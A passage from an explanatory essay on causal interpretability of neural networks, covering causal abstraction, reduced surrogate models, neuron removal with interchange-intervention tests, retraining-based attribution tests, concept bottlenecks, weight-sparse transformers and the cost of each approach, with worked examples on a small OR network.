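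The account also explains why leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. The better explanation is that the target was red. An abstraction likewise ignores differences that don't matter when it merges many activation values into one value of a variable. Geiger and colleagues compare the result to what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level of explanation, which lies between the biochemistry of a brain and its observable behaviour.

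The OR network has at least two abstractions, "A OR B" and "count, then correct". Both can be valid accounts of the algorithm it runs, because they describe the effects of different interventions and don't contradict each other. Similarly, a gas has both a temperature and moving molecules, and one description doesn't refute the other.

A more serious difficulty is that the alignment map, if it can be any function, may itself do the computation attributed to the network. A successful match then shows little about the network. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps for this reason. Researchers who claim that a network carries out an algorithm should therefore specify the alignment map as well as the interventions and inputs they tested.

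## Building a reduced causal model from the network

Interchange interventions can test an algorithm, but someone has to propose one first. That is feasible for a price check, but nobody can write a plausible algorithm for telling two species of bird apart in a photograph. Researchers can instead derive a simpler causal model from the network itself. They can choose new variables that summarise the network's activity and fit equations that predict them, or keep some of the neurons and remove the rest with algebra.

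*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives this approach some theoretical support by proving that an existing causal discovery algorithm can find a causal abstraction without an initial hypothesis, assuming that many of the low-level variables carry out similar functions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that stands in for the network. An analyst has to specify which kinds of model are allowed, which causal questions the surrogate should answer, and how to measure its errors. A surrogate that does well on one set of questions may do badly on another.

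### Fitting an equation for each filter

Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, built an SCM of an image classifier with one variable for each convolutional filter:

1. Take the graph from the architecture. The parents of a filter are all the filters in the previous layer.
2. Turn each filter's response to an image, which is a grid of numbers, into a single number. They used the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
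3. Run the images through the network, set a random 10% of a layer's filters to zero, and record the responses downstream. Add these to the data from normal runs.
4. For each filter, fit a regression that predicts its norm from the norms of its parents.
5. Set one filter's norm to zero in the fitted model and measure the fall in the model's accuracy. Repeat for the other filters and rank them by this fall.

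The reduced causal model uses regressions because a full table of probabilities would be impossibly large. A filter with 256 parents would need a table with 2^256 (about 10^77) rows, even if each parent could only be on or off.

The norm suits the intervention in step 5 because it is zero only when the filter's whole response is zero. It suits other interventions less well. Many different responses have the same nonzero norm and may affect the next layer differently, so "set the norm to 5" is ambiguous in the same way as "raise total cholesterol".

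Narendra and colleagues checked the fitted models by using them to classify images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The last column of the table gives the smallest possible share of images that one model classifies correctly and the other does not. This share follows from the two accuracies if both refer to the same images.

| Network | SCM accuracy | Network accuracy | Minimum disagreement |
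|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.8% |
| LeNet5 | 0.830 | 0.706 | 12.4% |
| ResNet32 | 0.727 | 0.924 | 19.7% |

Narendra and colleagues call these accuracies "reasonable and satisfactory", but the SCM for LeNet5 is more accurate than LeNet5, which is a sign that it is a poor copy. A faithful copy would repeat the network's mistakes, whereas this SCM is right and LeNet5 is wrong on at least 12.4% of the images. The result for VGG19 looks much better because the two accuracies are similar, but the SCM and the network would disagree on 18.8% of the images if they made their mistakes on different ones.

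ResNet32 has shortcut connections that skip layers. A graph with edges only between neighbouring layers leaves these out, which may partly explain the poor result.

Narendra and colleagues also tried a binary encoding, which records only whether a filter's norm is below a threshold slightly above its average. For VGG19, the best method predicted these bits with an average accuracy of 98.7%, yet the complete SCM classified images less accurately than random guessing. They suggest that one bit per filter loses too much information. The 98.7% may also overstate how well the method predicts, since most norms probably fall below a threshold set above the average, in which case always predicting "below" would score well too.

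In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a related problem in transformers trained on balanced brackets and code completion. They simplified the models' internal representations by clustering them or reducing their dimensions. The simplified versions matched the originals well on inputs like those in training, but less well on inputs that tested whether the model had learned a general rule. Sometimes the simplified version failed where the original generalised, and sometimes it generalised better than the original. Someone who studied only the simplified version could therefore credit the network with a rule it had not learned.

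### Comparing predictions with real ablations

Narendra and colleagues list the three most important and three least important filters in nine layers of VGG19. They do not compare this ranking with the effect of ablating the same filters in the real network, so it is evidence about the fitted SCM and not about VGG19. In another experiment they remove real filters in order of the variance of their responses, but this tests variance as a measure of importance, not the SCM. Checking the ranking against ablation would need no retraining, only a run over the test images with each filter set to zero.

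Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did make this kind of comparison, for a simpler surrogate called COAR. They explain one image at a time. They ablate random sets of filters and record the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. They then fit a linear regression,

margin ≈ b + Σ w_i k_i

where k_i is 1 if filter i is on and 0 if it is ablated. The weight w_i is the filter's estimated contribution. Finally, they predict the results of new random ablations and compare these predictions with what the network does.

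For a ResNet-18 with 2,306 filters, the regression was fitted to 50,000 ablations, each of 10% of the filters. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.74 with the actual results on new sets of the same size, and 0.68 on sets of 15%. For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.65 on sets of 5%. Adding up the effects of single ablations, which miss interactions between filters, gave a correlation of only 0.34.

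Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose eight filters to ablate in the ResNet-50. This lowered its accuracy on photographs of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing its overall accuracy.

A high correlation still does not mean that the surrogate describes how the components combine. On the input (1, 1) in the OR network, let k1 and k2 record whether h1 and h2 are on. The best linear fit over the four possible ablations is

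y ≈ 0.25 + 0.5 k1 + 0.5 k2

Its predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with the real outputs. But it predicts that each ablation lowers y by 0.5, whereas in the network the first ablation has no effect and the second lowers y by 1.

### Concepts as variables

A model with one variable per filter is hard to read even if it is accurate. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, therefore built a causal model from learned concepts. They trained three or four autoencoders at different depths of an image classifier. Each one compresses a layer's activations into a smaller set of images, called concept images, and reconstructs the activations from them. Training had three goals:

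- The reconstructed activations should resemble the originals.
- The classifier should give the same output probabilities when it uses the reconstruction. This goal had much more weight than the first.
- The concept images should be sparse, smooth and independent of one another, so that people can interpret them.

The researchers then set each concept image to zero with a probability of 0.1 and recorded how later concepts and the classification changed. They averaged each concept image into one number and sorted the numbers into two bins, roughly "high" and "low". They then fitted a Bayesian network to these data, which is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable. In this network, the concepts at one depth depend on those at the previous depth.

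They measured a concept's importance by its *expected causal effect* on an output:

Σ_x P(x | evidence) [P(output | do(x)) − P(output)]

The evidence can include the output itself. Suppose all we know about the OR network is that y = 1, with the four input combinations equally likely beforehand. Then x1 is 1 with probability ⅔. Setting x1 to 1 raises the probability that y is 1 from 0.75 to 1, and setting it to 0 lowers it to 0.5. The expected effect is ⅔ × 0.25 − ⅓ × 0.25, or about 0.08. If we did not know y, the two effects would have equal weight and cancel.

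In a VGG16 network that detects pedestrians, a concept that the researchers interpreted as a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097, compared with 0.0007 for one they interpreted as feet. They based these interpretations on the photographs with the most similar concept images.

These numbers come from the Bayesian network, and Harradon and colleagues do not report how well it predicts interventions it was not fitted to. This is a serious gap, because averaging discards where in the image a concept appears, and sorting into two bins discards most of the remaining information. The failure of the binary encoding for VGG19 shows that such losses can matter. They also intervene in a classifier with autoencoders inserted, whose activations differ slightly from those of the original.

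The method may produce fewer unrealistic activations, because a decoder trained on real activations could preserve the usual correlations between neurons. Harradon and colleagues expect this but do not test it, and a concept image set entirely to zero may itself be unusual.

*Circuit Tracing* describes a more recent surrogate, a "replacement model" that uses a transcoder in place of the MLPs in an 18-layer language model. It too is easier to read than the network but only approximates it.

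### Removing neurons exactly

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) keeps the network's own neurons as variables and changes as few equations as possible. It replaces some neurons in a layer with constants, or with affine functions (weighted sums plus a constant) of the remaining neurons, then folds the replacements into the next layer.

Suppose the next layer computes u = Wa + b from the activations a. Let W_j be the column of W that holds neuron j's outgoing weights. Setting a_j to a constant c gives

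u = W′a′ + (b + c W_j)

where W′ and a′ leave out neuron j. The neuron is gone, and its constant contribution is now part of b. In the OR network, replacing g with its mean over the four inputs, 0.25, leaves y = h1 + h2 − 0.25. The best affine replacement is g ≈ −0.25 + 0.5 h1 + 0.5 h2, which leaves y = 0.25 + 0.5 h1 + 0.5 h2.

The folding is exact, so the smaller network gives the same outputs that the original would give under the same intervention. All of the error comes from replacing the neurons, and anyone can measure it by running both networks. In a fitted surrogate, every equation may be slightly wrong, and the errors can build up from layer to layer. But the exact method keeps unlabeled neurons as its variables, so reducing a layer from 256 neurons to 128 doesn't make it much easier to understand.

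Engineers use the same folding to compress networks. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) replaces each of the neurons whose activations vary least by its mean activation. Removing 20% of the MLP neurons from DeiT-Base, an image transformer, lowered its accuracy only from 81.7% to 80.9%. Removing 55% lowered it to 57.6%, and ten further passes through the training data brought it back to 80.7%. That is a good result for compression but a problem for explanation, because the extra training changes the remaining weights and the final network may no longer work in the same way as the original.

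### Choosing which neurons to remove

Asiaee's main score for neuron j is

s_j = Var(a_j) · ‖W_j‖²

Each neuron's score is the variance of its activation multiplied by the squared length of its outgoing weight vector. If the logits depend linearly on the neuron, the best constant to replace its activation with is the mean, and the score equals the average squared change in the logits caused by this replacement. The method removes the neurons with the lowest scores.

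For g in the OR network, the score equals the actual mean squared error. With g fixed at 0.25, the outputs for the four inputs are −0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.75, instead of 0, 1, 1 and 1. The mean squared error is (3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625)/4 = 0.1875. The variance of g is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and its outgoing weight is −1, so the score is also 0.1875. The affine replacement reduces the error to 0.0625.

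The score can mislead if a neuron also acts through a later nonlinearity. The variance of h1 is 0.25 and its weight in y is 1, so its score would be at least 0.25. But fixing h1 at its mean of 0.5 gives an error of only 0.125, because g partly offsets the change. Removing h1 therefore does less damage than removing g, even though h1 has the higher score.

Adding up scores also ignores interactions between neurons. Two neurons with equal activations and opposite outgoing weights cancel out, so removing both changes nothing, even if each has a high score. Asiaee found large interactions of this kind in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. With a more elaborate score based on the curvature of the loss, removing neurons in two rounds and recomputing the scores in between raised IIA from 0.584 to 0.614.

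The outgoing weights matter because the scale of a ReLU neuron is arbitrary. We can multiply everything that enters g by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

g′ = ReLU(10 h1 + 10 h2 − 10), y = h1 + h2 − 0.1 g′

The network computes the same function as before. The neuron's variance rises a hundredfold, to 18.75, but its squared outgoing weight falls to 0.01, so the score is still 0.1875.

To test this, Asiaee rescaled each of the 256 neurons in the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, then compared the half that each method kept before and after rescaling. The overlap, meaning the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was 1.000 for the score and 0.346 for variance alone, about the same as the 0.333 for random selection.

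A method for explaining a network's computation should pass this test, because rescaling does not change what the network does. But the test is deliberately extreme, and it does not show that variance performs badly on trained networks that have not been rescaled. On the original classifier, the two methods gave almost the same results.

### Swapping activations in both networks

To test whether a reduced network is a causal abstraction of the original, Asiaee runs both networks on a base input and a source input. Each remaining neuron has a 50% chance of taking its value from the source input, and both networks get the same swaps. The removed neurons keep their base values in the original network and their constants in the reduced one. A swap succeeds if the two networks choose the same class. The alignment map cannot perform any of the computation because it is fixed in advance, with each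 remaining neuron mapped to itself.

A theorem connects IIA to the error in the logits. Let D be the average squared distance between the two networks' logits under the swaps. Let the margin be the gap between the two highest logits in the original. Then, for any ε > 0,

IIA ≥ 1 − P(margin ≤ 2ε) − D/ε²

The bound holds because a class that leads by more than 2ε stays in the lead if every logit changes by at most ε. The second term covers cases with smaller leads, and the third limits how often a logit changes by more than ε. If the margin is always at least γ, the bound simplifies to IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/γ². For example, with a margin of 4 and D = 0.1, IIA is at least 0.975.

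The bound can be far below the real IIA. Suppose the OR network outputs "true" when y is above 0.5, so the margin is always 0.5. With g fixed at its mean, D is 0.1875, and the bound is 1 − 0.75/0.25 = −2, which is uninformative. Yet the reduced network is correct after every swap of h1 or h2, so its real IIA is 1.

The table gives the measured IIA for the CIFAR-10 classifier and for ResNet-56, which sorts photographs into 100 classes. Neither network had further training after the reduction.

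| Neurons kept | CIFAR-10: score | CIFAR-10: variance | CIFAR-10: random | ResNet-56: score | ResNet-56: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.628 | 0.620 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.538 | 0.369 | 0.361 |
| 25% | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.378 | 0.159 | 0.152 |

The score clearly beats random selection on CIFAR-10, but its advantage over variance is too small to be statistically reliable at 75% and 50%. More importantly, the reduced networks are poor abstractions under these swaps unless they keep most of the neurons.

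When Asiaee removed half of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier, its accuracy was still 98.0%, but its IIA was 0.782. In the original network, the removed neurons carry information about the base image, which the reduced network has lost. The swaps reveal this loss, which ordinary accuracy would have missed.

Accuracy after further training is even less informative, because the training can make up for the loss of whichever neurons were removed. One transformer had an accuracy of 84.6% before neurons were removed from its final block. After ten more passes through the training data, its accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that figure for all six methods of choosing which neurons to remove. When a quarter of the neurons were kept, random selection gave the highest accuracy, 85.3%.

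Affine replacements gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, their IIA was only 0.388 with 75% of the neurons kept, far below that of random selection with constants. In the transformer, accuracy fell to between 2.6% and 4.4% before the extra training. Asiaee suggests that the more flexible replacements can overfit the data used to choose them. On MNIST, however, merging neurons with affine functions worked well under milder swaps. With 64 of 512 neurons left, it gave an IIA of 0.929, compared with 0.633 for variance-based removal.

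Another test used a network trained to compute (x1 AND x2) XOR (x3 OR x4), where XOR is true if exactly one side is true. With 32 of 64 neurons kept, accuracy was 100% and IIA was 0.927. These figures show that half of the neurons nearly suffice, but they don't establish Asiaee's conclusion that the method recovers the circuit's true structure. Recovering the structure would also require finding which of those neurons represent the AND and the OR.

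The tests take little time. On MNIST, scoring the neurons on 2,000 images took about 180 milliseconds, folding in the constants took less than 0.1 milliseconds, and 2,000 swaps took less than 8 milliseconds. The swaps were fast because the earlier activations were already stored, so only the final layer had to run again.

A reduced network's IIA depends heavily on how many neurons are swapped. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee computes confidence intervals for IIA that stay valid even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early. When each neuron had a 50% chance of being swapped, no reduced MNIST network could be certified as having an IIA of at least 0.90, and the highest estimate was 0.689. With a 10% chance, several could be certified. A network that kept the 256 neurons with the highest variance had an estimated IIA of 0.990, and 64 tests were enough to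 certify it at 0.90.

The milder test is also easier to pass without responding to the swaps. If only a tenth of the neurons change, the original network will often give the same answer as before, so a reduced network that ignores the change could still match it, as with the idle neuron k. Even a network that kept 256 neurons at random had an IIA of 0.954.

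## What is saved by not retraining

Retraining can be part of explanation in two ways. An analyst can remove a component, retrain the network and measure how much performance it loses. Or a developer can train a new network with a design that people can understand, instead of explaining the existing one.

### Removing a component and training again

Suppose a network has 10,000 components, and we want to know how each affects the output on 100 pairs of base and source inputs. Exact activation patching takes one million forward passes, one for each component and pair, plus 200 to record the normal activations. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the same effects, takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes. Removing each component in turn and retraining takes 10,000 training runs.

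We can compare these on one scale by counting a backward pass as two forward passes and assuming that each training run goes through the 60,000 MNIST training images ten times.

| Method | Work | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each component and retrain | 10,000 training runs | 18 billion |
| Exact activation patching | 1,000,200 forward passes | 1 million |
| Attribution patching | 200 forward and 100 backward passes | 400 |

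Even a single training run of this digit classifier takes 1.8 million passes, which is more computation than patching every component exactly. Patching is also practical for much larger networks. A million exact patches would take about two and a half hours at the speed Zhang and colleagues recorded for neurons in Gemma-2-9B.

Patching shows what a trained network does with a component, while retraining shows whether a network could learn to do without it. Suppose we delete h1 and g from the OR network, connect h2 to both inputs and train again. Training can produce h2 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and y = 1 − h2, which gives the correct output for all four inputs. The retrained network doesn't need h1 or g, but in the original network, switching both off on the input (1, 0) lowers y from 1 to 0.

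Brief fine-tuning takes less compute than training from scratch but has the same drawback. Asiaee's transformer, for example, recovered about equally well regardless of which neurons were missing.

### Retraining to test input attributions

The best case for retraining comes from tests of input attributions. A common test covers the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. As Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out, the fall may reflect unfamiliar images as well as lost information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate the two with a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain):

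1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A good attribution method should cause a steep fall.

An experiment with random pixels shows why ROAR retrains networks after removing pixels. When a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced, the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information. Under ROAR, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine 15 noisy estimates,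 did far better.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data where they knew which features were informative. Each example has 16 features,

x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10

and the label is whether z is positive. Only four entries of the vector a are nonzero, so only four features depend on z. The noise η affects all 16. Removing the other 12 features quickly lowered the accuracy of a fixed linear model, but it did not affect retrained models at all. They treat the first result as an error, because the 12 features contain no information about the label.

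Yet the fixed model does depend on the 12 uninformative features, as the test without retraining showed. The noise η appears in all 16 features, so a least-squares fit uses the 12 to help subtract it from the informative four, and replacing the 12 with constants spoils the subtraction. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four alone, so ROAR was also right that the 12 are not needed for prediction.

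*GANMEX* (2020) makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that ROAR evaluates a series of new models and so measures which features matter in the dataset more than which matter to the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the attributions. They reply that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, the inputs may simply have been redundant. A retrained network may also learn from the pattern of removed pixels, since a bird-shaped gap still reveals the bird's outline.

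ROAR also takes a lot of computation. With 18 methods, five levels of removal, three datasets and five repeats, the original study required 1,350 training runs of a ResNet-50. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs for eight methods, and left out ImageNet for that reason. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also limited the test to CIFAR-10 because of the computation required. In that test, removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients did not lower the accuracy of retrained networks. Integrated Gradients therefore did poorly at finding the information in an image, but the test does not show whether the original network used those pixels.

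### Concept bottlenecks

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction. One type, the concept bottleneck model, first predicts a set of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct it and have the model recompute the label. The user is intervening on a variable whose intended meaning is known in advance, so there is no need to search for an alignment.

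However, developers need a concept label for every training example, and the model loses any information the concepts leave out. The bottleneck can also leak. If the model passes on a probability rather than a yes or no, the exact value can carry information unrelated to the named concept.

Standard bottlenecks also treat every concept as a direct cause of the label. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a lung cancer model built this way could suggest that treating a cough would lower the risk of cancer. Their version arranges the concepts in a causal graph and predicts each concept from its parents:

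V_i = Σ_j θ_ij V_j

A separate small network computes new weights θ for each input. Experts can supply the graph, or a causal discovery algorithm can produce it and a language model can then resolve any uncertain arrows. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Linear concept bottleneck | Causal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 80.0 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| Faces | 75.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
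| Birds | 60.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| Simulated patient monitoring, some concepts removed | 62.8 | 52.7 | 60.5 |

The causal version recovers most of the lost accuracy, partly because information from the input can bypass the concepts through the weights θ. This bypass limits what its explanations can establish. In the graph for one experiment on photographs of faces, "attractive" affects "should be hired" only through "qualified". When the researchers fixed "qualified", the effect of "attractive" therefore fell to exactly zero, while it persisted in the standard bottlenecks. But attractiveness in the photograph could still affect the decision, because the network computes the weights in the hiring equation from the photograph.

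The graph is meant to describe the world, but it may be wrong. On a dataset with 17 true arrows, the automatic procedure made 7 errors, and on one with 66 it made 22. Such errors make the network a poor guide to what would happen in the world. The explanation can still be faithful to the network, because the network computes along whatever graph it is given.

A middle course is to add to a bottleneck that already exists. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, freeze a trained bottleneck and train only a small module that records how its concepts vary together. When a user corrects one concept, the module adjusts the related ones. They timed the alternatives on photographs of 200 species of bird:

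| Model | Training time (seconds) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 7,204 | 67.4% |
| Bottleneck with related concepts, trained from scratch | 8,134 | 65.5% |
| Module added to a frozen bottleneck | 740 | 68.4% |
| The same module, trained on simulated corrections | 14,084 | 68.2% |

Training the module takes about a tenth of the time only if the bottleneck already exists. Starting from nothing takes 7,944 seconds, only slightly less than the 8,134 for training everything together. Training on simulated corrections makes the module better at using them, but takes longer than training either full model. There can still be good reasons to leave a trained model unchanged. Hoffmann and colleagues mention medical models that a regulator has already approved, where switching the module off restores the approved predictions exactly.

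### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Distributed alignment search keeps a network fixed and looks for the part that acts like a variable of an algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, instead choose the part in advance, then train the weights until swapping its activations has the effect that the algorithm predicts. This method, interchange intervention training (IIT), uses the same kind of loss as the search. If the loss is zero for every pair of base and source inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for swaps of that variable. Training rarely reaches zero loss, so researchers still have to measure IIA afterwards.

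Their smallest example is a network that computes AND correctly on all four inputs but passes only 26 of 32 swaps, an IIA of 81.25%. One training update raised this to 100% without changing any of the four answers. The algorithm describes the updated network well, but it still describes the original poorly. Training a network to fit an explanation therefore doesn't confirm that explanation for the original network.

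In a larger test, a network receives an image of four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. In the test images, digits appear in positions where they were never the answer during training.

| Training | Test accuracy | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Standard, with extra images made by swapping digits | 90.90% | 92.00% |
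| IIT | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| IIT, with probes trained alongside | 96.01% | 96.64% |

So IIT can improve accuracy as well as interpretability, at least when the training data omit cases that the algorithm covers. It also depends on the researcher making good choices, which in this task meant choosing an early layer and allowing swaps between different positions in the square. Without those swaps, test accuracy was 0.09%. In a task about following written commands in a grid, even the best IIT model got only 14.72% right when the route went in a new direction.

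A third experiment used BERT to judge how two sentences relate. Training on extra examples gave perfect accuracy but very low IIA, whereas IIT brought both close to 100%. Only the network trained with IIT was shown to store the relation between phrases at the chosen place. The other network might compute the same relation elsewhere, and an alignment search could check this without retraining.

### Weight-sparse transformers

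IIT requires an algorithm from the start. A less demanding option is to make the network simple enough that people can read whatever algorithm it learns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI language models on Python code. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

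They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, setting everything else to its mean activation. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Early neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head later copies the type to the end.

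Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This suggests that a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes, which the complete model did make. Because this prediction came from the mechanism, its success is strong evidence that the circuit is right. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

These models are easier to study, but the researchers still needed roughly a day of work for each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and they had picked those three for their apparent simplicity. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which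 is not true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one. "Bridges" translate activations between the two at every layer, and training is meant to make runs that pass partly through each model produce the same output as the ordinary model. The ordinary model doesn't change, but the sparse one is a surrogate, so its circuits explain the original only as far as interventions on the two models agree. The results are preliminary.

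### An interpretable language model with 8 billion weights

The largest test of built-in interpretability comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has a concept layer between the transformer and the output. The score for each possible token y is a sum,

logit(y) = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

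so the contribution of every concept can be read directly from an ordinary run. The model also learns by filling in masked tokens. A mask is therefore a familiar way to represent a missing word, unlike the blank inputs used to test most models.

Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations added after training are not guaranteed to be faithful. Ordinary training rewards good predictions, but it doesn't require the activations to divide into meaningful variables or the network to respond sensibly when an input is missing. They say an attribution is faithful only if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions and training has prepared the network for those interventions. Existing methods may meet both conditions, but only by chance.

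This is a fair objection to trusting an explanation without testing it. But an explanation can be true without a guarantee, and anyone can test its predictions by intervening on the network. Models already in use also need explaining. A bank that has to explain last month's decision needs to explain the network that made it. A new network might reach the same decision for different reasons, since, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, equally accurate models can work differently inside.

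Building the structure into the model did not guarantee that interventions would work either. After the main training run, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the direction was added. Short phases of training on such interventions, together with other changes, raised the average score for expressing the chosen concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

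The guarantee also covers only the last step. The sum shows which concepts raised a logit, but not how the transformer computed those concepts. On average, the concept layer accounts for 88% of the size of the logit contributions, but that figure includes unknown concepts, which have no labels set in advance. A language model rated how well the known concepts matched the words they promote, at an average of 3.8 out of 5.

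The main training run used 320 A100 processors for about 21 days, or 161,000 processor-hours. Before that, the company had to build a library of concepts. Language models attached about 500 million descriptive tags to 44 million passages, and the researchers grouped the tags into 33,732 labels. They then trained another model to apply these labels to 1.5 trillion tokens of text. In 55% of responses in a study, human readers judged that the words most typical of a concept formed a recognisable idea.

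Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six other models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, range from 48.2% to 67.3% and average 57.8%. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B scores 33.6% and five other tuned models average 45.4%. These comparisons can't show how much interpretability lowers the scores, because the models also differ in data and compute.

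Smaller experiments isolate the concept layer's effect on performance by training models with and without it on the same data. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. However, the layer made up about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest interpretable models at a disadvantage and makes the larger ones appear to improve faster with scale, so it is hard to tell from these fits whether the reduction stays fixed.

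### The costs of leaving the weights alone

Some methods that keep the weights fixed also need a lot of compute. A typical ImageNet training run processes 1.3 million images about 90 times, which is equivalent to roughly 350 million forward passes on single images. Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley values for Inception-v3 took 576 million forward passes even by the lower estimate, more than training the network once.

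Alignment searches can also require many training runs. Testing four algorithms at 20 token positions in each of 32 layers takes 2,560 small runs if every combination needs its own rotation. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders have to be trained on activations from large amounts of text, usually separately for each layer. Once trained, they can be used for many questions, so the initial training matters less to someone who plans to study the same model for a long time. Narendra and colleagues' surrogate needed a fitted equation for every filter.

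None of these figures includes human work. Somebody has to write pairs of inputs that differ in the right way, propose an algorithm, and decide what a neuron or feature represents. People still have to interpret what automated searches such as ACDC find. Built-in concepts move some of this work before training, because someone has to decide in advance which concepts the model will need.

Ji and colleagues say that explanations added after training often take a lot of computation. That is true of some methods, but the comparison with built-in explanations also depends on how many explanations are needed. A bottleneck supplies an explanation with every prediction, while attribution patching takes three passes for each one. Building in the explanation may take less computation overall if a company is about to train a model anyway and must explain every output, but almost certainly not if it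 only has a few questions about an existing model.

No experiment described here measures the whole trade-off. Hoffmann and colleagues measured time, but only for different kinds of bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues compared matched models by their loss and did not test how well patching could have explained the ordinary ones. Geiger and colleagues applied the same intervention test to networks with and without special training, but did not measure the effort needed to find a better alignment in the ordinary networks. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same task and the same amount of computing and human time, then test how well each explanation predicts the effects of new interventions on the network it describes.

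## Measuring whether an attribution is faithful

If a circuit produces a behaviour, the network should keep the behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and lose it when the circuit itself is ablated. Arora and colleagues tested both predictions for their neuron circuits with two ratios. Faithfulness is the share of the metric that remains when only the circuit is intact. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is ablated, so low completeness is good, despite the name. Both ratios equal 0 for the fully ablated network and 1 for the intact network.

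The table gives both scores for three circuits in the OR network on the input (1, 1), with y as the metric. In the intact network, y is 1. Ablating every component lowers it to 0 with zero ablation and to 0.75 with mean ablation.

| Circuit | Faithfulness (zero) | Completeness (zero) | Faithfulness (mean) | Completeness (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| h1, h2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
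| h1, h2, g | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With zero ablation, h1 alone has perfect faithfulness, although it is only part of the computation. Its completeness of 1 shows that something is missing, because h2 produces the same output without h1.

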